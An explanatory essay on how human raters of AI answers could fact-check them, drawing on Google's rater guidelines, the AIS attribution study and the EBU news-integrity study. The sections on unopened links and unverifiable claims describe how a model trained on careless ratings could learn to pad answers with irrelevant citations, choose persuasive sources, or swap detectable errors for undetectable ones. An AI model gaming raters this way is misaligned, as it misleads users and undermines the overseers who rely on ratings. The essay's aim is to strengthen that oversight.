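Some rating jobs already include parts of a fact-checker's routine. Google has raters look up the reputation of websites, researchers have had raters compare statements with their sources, and broadcasters have had journalists score AI answers about the news. The instructions for these jobs are a good place to start, because people have used them on thousands of pages and answers.

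### Rating schemes that already include them

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), usually called the Search Quality Rater Guidelines, is the manual for the people who score its search results. Outside companies employ all of these raters. Google put their number at about 16,000 in 2023, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026).

For these raters, reputation research is "required for all PQ rating tasks", where PQ stands for page quality. They have to look for independent information about the site and its authors, and be sceptical of what the site claims about itself. Google suggests searches such as `ibm -site:ibm.com`, which finds pages about IBM outside IBM's own website.

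This is lateral reading, though it isn't called that. The minus sign would have removed some of the useless results Historian K got when she searched for minimumwage.com, though pages from the institute that ran the site could still have appeared.

Google also asks raters to research a site's reputation on the page's subject, because a site can be good for funny videos but untrustworthy about money. If raters can't find a small site's reputation, they don't count this for or against it, but look more closely at the page itself.

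All of this is a check on the source. The current edition, from September 2025, added examples for rating AI Overviews. But a quality score for a page can't show whether an overview reported the page correctly.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduces a support check called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The rater first reads the text without its source and answers a question such as "Is all of the information relayed by the system summary interpretable to you?" The reply "he was 25 years old" fails if nobody can tell who "he" is. The rater sees the source only after answering this question, then decides whether it fully supports the text, meaning that it would be accurate to put "according to the source" in front of the text. The text fails if a detail is slightly changed or a piece of context is missing.

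Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, used the scheme, with five judging each item. Any two raters agreed on whether the source supported the text 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. As expected, when models trained for one of the tasks answered without seeing the source, it supported only 22% to 25% of their understandable answers, compared with 87% to 88% when they had seen it. Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to other tests, so an accurate summary of a lobbyist's page passes.

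The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC came closer to a full fact-check. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They scored accuracy and sourcing separately. For sourcing, they asked, "Are the claims in the response supported by the source the assistant provides?" They also rated whether each answer separated opinion from fact, included opinions added by the assistant and gave enough context. For each criterion, they chose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

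Of the answers checked, 45% had a significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three assistants.

The answers date from May and June 2025 and came from free versions of the assistants, so the rates are weak evidence about today's products. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people would not add. The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The study is more useful here as an example of how to set up the scoring.

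Around the time of the AIS study, AI developers tried to make the rater's job easier by having models supply the evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers, so the people comparing those answers did not have to research each question themselves. Raters of DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the accompanying quotation supported it. DeepMind's researchers pointed out, however, that a supported claim can still be false, and OpenAI's researchers warned that a capable model could pick sources because people were likely to find them convincing.

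### What a model learns from unopened links

Many AI answers have links but no quotations, so raters see the evidence only if they open the links. Suppose raters compare an answer with five links, none of which support it, with an answer with two links that do. Raters who open the links always choose the second answer, and the others always choose the one with more links.

If raters open the links in 30% of such comparisons, the answer with five links wins 70% of the time. To reproduce these choices, the reward model has to give it a higher score, by:

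ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Training then makes the AI model produce more answers of this kind. The supported answer gets the higher score only if raters open the links in more than half of the comparisons. If they open them in 60%, the difference is ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41.

Even then, a reward model that reads only the answers can't distinguish a supporting link from an irrelevant one. It might instead learn that raters dislike long lists of links or prefer certain publishers, and the AI model would then cite fewer pages or better-known publishers. To learn whether a link supports a claim, the reward model needs the relevant passages from the cited pages or the rater's verdict on each claim.

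This is an inference from how the training works, not a finding about a particular product. But in *Search Arena*, irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost as much as supporting ones did, and training on such votes would teach a model to add links whether or not they support its answer.

### Leaving the answer before scoring it

The simplest way to build lateral reading into the job is to lock the scoring buttons until the rater has opened a cited page and run a search elsewhere. This should mean fewer scores based only on an answer's tone or layout. The 24 minutes allotted to the minimum wage answer already include time for these steps. The lock should apply only to answers that make factual claims, because a compulsory search would be a waste for a poem or computer code.

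A rater can get past the lock by opening a page, ignoring it and coming back. In *Pander Score* (2026), a study of how far AI models defer to their users, one task had a median length of 340 words, which takes about 82 seconds to read at a normal pace. The median rater spent 49 seconds on it. Reading 340 words in that time would require over 400 words a minute and leave no time to think, so many raters probably skimmed.

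A better test is to ask for something the rater can learn only by looking outside the answer. For the link to minimumwage.com, an employer could ask who is behind the site. The site did not name the public relations firm that ran it, so a rater who had read only the site would get this wrong. The employer can ask such questions about a few answers whose facts it already knows, and pay a bonus for correct responses. In the experiments by Panizza and colleagues, payment improved people's verdicts more than fact-checking tips did.

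The screen should not prefill the search box with a sentence from the answer, because copying an article's words into a search led people to poor results in experiments by Aslett and colleagues. It could instead offer a search for the publisher's name that excludes the publisher's own site, as Google does in its manual.

The evidence for this practice comes from students and from adults judging Facebook posts. Neither group rated AI answers for a living or had a locked button. It is reasonable to expect some benefit for raters, but its size is a guess.

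### Separate fields for the three checks

The rater's screen could have two menus for each claim, one for the support check (supported, contradicted or no evidence) and one for the claim check (true, false or unresolved). The source check needs only one entry per publisher. The minimum wage answer, with ten claims and four publishers, would take 24 entries (10 + 10 + 4) instead of one score.

Once the rater has done the check, most of these entries take a second or two to record. A program could also split the answer into claims beforehand, as one did for Xu and colleagues, as long as the rater can correct the list when the program drops a phrase such as "in 2014".

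If an answer gets only one score, a developer cannot tell whether it lost points for a false statement or a bad link, and the two need different fixes. In the Washington minimum wage example, the figure was right but the link was wrong. Even the EBU scheme combined some problems that are worth separating. Its sourcing category included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources, and one evaluator also used it to criticise an answer for citing a satirical programme.

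The fields are useful only if the developer keeps them apart. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), a study of whether AI responses follow a policy, combines five human ratings into one number. Factual quality has a weight of 0.10, and each rating counts for up to 3 points. A response with full marks for everything except facts, where it scored zero, would get a loss of:

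1 − (0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 3) / 3 = 0.10

The loss ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), so this response would look nearly perfect. The weights may suit a study of policy, but a developer who wanted accurate answers would need a different formula or a rule that a serious factual error fails the whole answer.

Raters can fill in the fields without checking by choosing "supported" and "true" every time. Most claims are both, so they would usually be right. An employer can catch this by including some true claims with irrelevant links and some false claims that the cited page supports. A rater who only guesses from whether the answer looks good won't notice that the two fields should differ.

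The AIS study directly tested the support question with paid raters. It also suggests that order matters, because raters were stricter about unclear text when they could not yet see the source. By analogy, raters should check support before they find out whether a claim is true, since knowing that it is true could make them too ready to say the page supports it. Nobody in that study used all three fields together, so the case for the complete form is still an inference.

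### A shared record of sources

In Google's scheme, every rater researches a site's reputation for every page-quality task. An employer could instead keep a shared record, so the first rater to encounter a publisher researches it and everyone else reads the result.

As an illustration, take 1,000 answers like the minimum wage example. Each has ten claims that need a one-minute support check and four citations to different publishers, which need 3.5 minutes each. Without a shared record, the checking takes:

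(1,000 × 10 × 1 + 4,000 × 3.5) / 60 = 400 hours

If the 4,000 citations come from only 800 publishers and the raters research each one once, it takes:

(1,000 × 10 × 1 + 800 × 3.5) / 60 ≈ 213 hours

The record saves almost half the time, and all of the saving comes from repeated publishers. If the same citations came from 3,000 publishers, the total would be about 342 hours. Looking up the record would add 11 hours, at ten seconds per citation.

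An employer could use some of the time saved for better research. The record saves time as long as researching each publisher takes less than 17.5 minutes (4,000 × 3.5 / 800). At ten minutes each, nearly three times as long as a rater working alone would have, the total is still only 300 hours.

The extra care is worthwhile because one wrong entry can affect many answers. Each entry in the example affects five citations on average, and an entry for a major news site could affect hundreds. If a rater working without a record mistakes the Employment Policies Institute for the Economic Policy Institute, one answer gets the wrong verdict, but in a shared record the same mistake affects every answer that cites either institute. The record should identify publishers by their web address, since these two have the same initials.

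Entries also go out of date. A site can change owners, and people sometimes buy an abandoned web address to profit from its old reputation, which Google's manual calls expired domain abuse. A rater who relied on the old entry would then trust the new owner's pages. Each entry therefore needs a date, and someone should check it again after a set period. Rechecking half of the 800 entries would take about 23 hours at the original 3.5 minutes each.

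A single grade for each publisher would also mislead raters when a source is reliable on only one subject. Cedella Marley's Facebook page is a good source for her visit to the museum but not for the museum's opening date. Splitting entries by subject solves part of this problem but raises the total from 213 to 260 hours, assuming an average of two subjects per publisher.

Recording facts about a source is safer than grading it. An entry can state who runs the site, who funds it and what they might gain, with links to the evidence. The rater then decides whether any of this matters for the claim. An entry like this for the Economic Policy Institute would lead a rater to check whether the answer said the estimate came from the institute, while a grade of "reliable" would not.

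The easiest way to misuse the record is to copy the entry without looking at the page. In the EBU study, Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. An entry describing Radio France as a respected broadcaster would have made this answer look better. Raters should therefore also record the kind of page, such as news, opinion, satire or advertising.

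The case for a shared record rests on this arithmetic and on how fact-checkers reuse earlier work, not on a trial with raters. An employer could test the idea cheaply by having some raters use the record and others work without it.

### Tracing upstream within a time limit

Raters can't trace every claim to its origin, but they can trace the ones that matter most to the question. For these, they could mark on the screen whether the cited page is the original source. If it isn't, they would enter the page it relied on, open that page, and repeat the check until they find the original or reach a time limit of, say, five minutes.

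Without a limit, one claim can use up the whole session. In the same answer about Musk, Gemini credited a claim about his appeal to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists to a Wikipedia page, without a link. According to the EBU report, Wikipedia credited "some media outlets" and referred to a Le Monde article behind a paywall. A rater without a subscription should record Le Monde as the last step and leave the claim unresolved, since more time would not help.

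Tracing two claims per answer for five minutes each would take 167 hours for 1,000 answers, as long as all the support checks, so it makes sense to limit tracing to claims about causes and other claims central to the question. In the minimum wage answer, tracing would show that the figure of a 2.7% fall in employment came from a working paper its authors had since revised. Neither a support check nor a shared record would show this.

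A rater in a hurry could mark the first page they open as the original source. To prevent this, the form can include a field for the sentence in which the author describes collecting the data or witnessing the event. A news report about a study has no such sentence, so the rater would have to go on to the study. Fact-checkers routinely trace claims this way, but the time limit and the form are proposals that still need a trial.

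### An evidence log that software partly fills in

Software can record searches, opened pages and times. The rater then only has to mark the passage each verdict is based on and add a sentence where the reasoning isn't obvious, such as when the number of states, thirty, comes from counting a list.

Writing out reasons takes raters a lot of time. In the pilot for the AIS study, raters had to justify their answers and took an average of 375 seconds for each item in a conversation task. When the main work began without this requirement, they took 137 seconds. The difference of about four minutes probably overstates the time spent writing, because the raters had also become more familiar with the task. With more practice, their average dropped to 73 seconds. Four extra minutes per answer would add 67 hours for 1,000 answers. The AIS form had only two questions, so explaining ten verdicts in full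 could take much longer.

Rashkin and colleagues used the justifications from the pilot to find common mistakes and improve the instructions, then stopped asking raters for them. A similar compromise would be sensible for other employers. New raters could explain every verdict, while experienced raters explain only a random sample that they can't predict. The automatic part of the log can continue for everyone, since it takes none of the raters' time.

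Random inspection is necessary because a developer is unlikely to notice careless work in the overall scores. According to Rijo, Google combines its raters' judgments into a score from 0 to 100. A Google vice-president testified that losing Wikipedia would lower that score by only about half a point, so a few raters who skip their research would probably have no visible effect.

A rater can fake the log, since a chatbot can write a plausible reason for any verdict in seconds. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), where readers compared writing by people and AI systems, the researchers required written reasons, ran them through an AI-text detector and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them. An employer that screened its staff this way would sometimes accuse an honest person. Marked passages are a better safeguard because a reviewer can open the page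 and see in a few seconds whether the passage is there and supports the verdict, whoever wrote the explanation.

### A "could not verify" verdict

Both the AIS and EBU schemes let people decline to judge. The broadcasters' journalists could answer "don't know", and the AIS raters could flag an item with a broken display or a source that only an expert would understand. Without such an option, raters have to guess, and the developer can't tell which ratings are guesses.

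A rater who can't settle a claim should select a reason, which takes only a moment: no time, no evidence found, or good evidence on both sides. The main danger is that raters will use this verdict to avoid hard claims. To discourage this, the form can require at least two searches in different words before it accepts "no evidence found". The employer can also compare how often different raters use the verdict on the same claims, and include some claims that look obscure but have a clear answer.

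Developers also have to decide how claims that raters can't verify affect the AI model's score. If the model loses a point for each claim that a rater disproves but nothing for a claim that nobody can verify, it can improve its score by replacing errors that raters can catch with errors that they can't. But if it also loses a full point for each unverified claim, it will lose points for true statements about obscure subjects and may learn to leave them out.

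One solution is to deduct points only when the answer presents an unverified claim as settled. An answer would lose points for stating the figure of 22 million workers as fact, but not for attributing it to the Economic Policy Institute. This should reward the AI model for showing how good its evidence is, but like the rest of the scoring, it is a proposal based on reasoning about incentives. It could fail if the model learned to add "reportedly" to everything, so raters would need to deduct points for unnecessary caution too.

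### A second checker and an adjudicator

Having a second rater repeat all 1,000 checks would take another 400 hours, but repeating a random tenth would take 40. The second rater should not see the first one's verdicts or log, and should research the publishers without using the shared record. Otherwise, both raters could make the same mistake because they read the same entry. The shared record therefore saves no time on second checks.

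When the two raters disagree, an adjudicator opens the evidence and decides. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces*, the study of AI policies, two volunteers rated 528 items independently, then worked through a queue of 100 together, or 19% of the total. Their task was different, but at that rate, 100 double-checked answers would produce about 19 discussions. If each took two people ten minutes, the discussions would take a little over six hours of their combined time.

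A majority vote cannot replace adjudication when raters share a tendency. In the AIS study's question-answering task, two raters agreed 89% of the time on whether the source supported the answer, but a rater and the researchers agreed only 78% of the time. The raters tended to be more lenient. In one case, they accepted an answer stating that John Mayer had founded a charity, while the researchers rejected it because the source referred to the founder only as "mayer". Either view is defensible, since the source also mentioned "john mayer items", but adding more raters would only have strengthened the lenient verdict.

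Rashkin and colleagues decided such hard cases themselves and added the recurring ones to the instructions. In audits of the summarising task, the share of good ratings then rose from 67% to 100%. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the first audit covered only about six ratings and a leader of the rating team carried it out. Still, it suggests that an adjudicator's decision, once added to the instructions, can settle similar cases in future as well as the one in dispute.

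Two raters who sit near each other can defeat a second check by agreeing on their answers first. Assigning second checks at random and without notice makes this harder. Shared habits are harder to detect than collusion, so the employer still needs some claims whose answers it has established separately (see the previous section).

### Newsroom practices that do not fit

Interviewing the speaker does not work with an AI model. When PolitiFact asked Garry Trudeau about gun deaths "at home", he could explain what he had meant. If a rater asks a chatbot what it meant, the reply is a new answer that may not explain how the first one came about, so the rater has to judge the words that a user would see.

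A right of reply, which gives people a chance to respond before a newsroom criticises them in public, has little purpose in rating. A rater's score is not a published accusation, and the model has no reputation to defend in the way a politician does. A real person accused in an answer does have an interest in responding, but a rater cannot write to everyone an answer mentions and wait days for replies. It makes more sense for the rater to flag a serious accusation so that the developer can deal with it separately.

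For the same reason, raters can't phone officials or witnesses about claims that have no public record, or travel to find them as Juan Moreno did. The broadcasters' journalists could also check answers against their organisation's archives. Radio France's transcript showed that Gemini had changed a quotation from the satirical programme. Most raters have only the open web, so for some claims the right verdict will be that they could not verify them.

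Raters can't spend days checking routine answers. PolitiFact's article on Joe Biden's motorway lanes took a day and a half, or about 12 working hours. At that pace, checking 1,000 answers with one difficult claim each would take 12,000 hours, thirty times the original budget. But an employer could send ten of the most important unresolved claims to a professional fact-checker, which would take about 120 hours, and later use the results as known answers to test raters.
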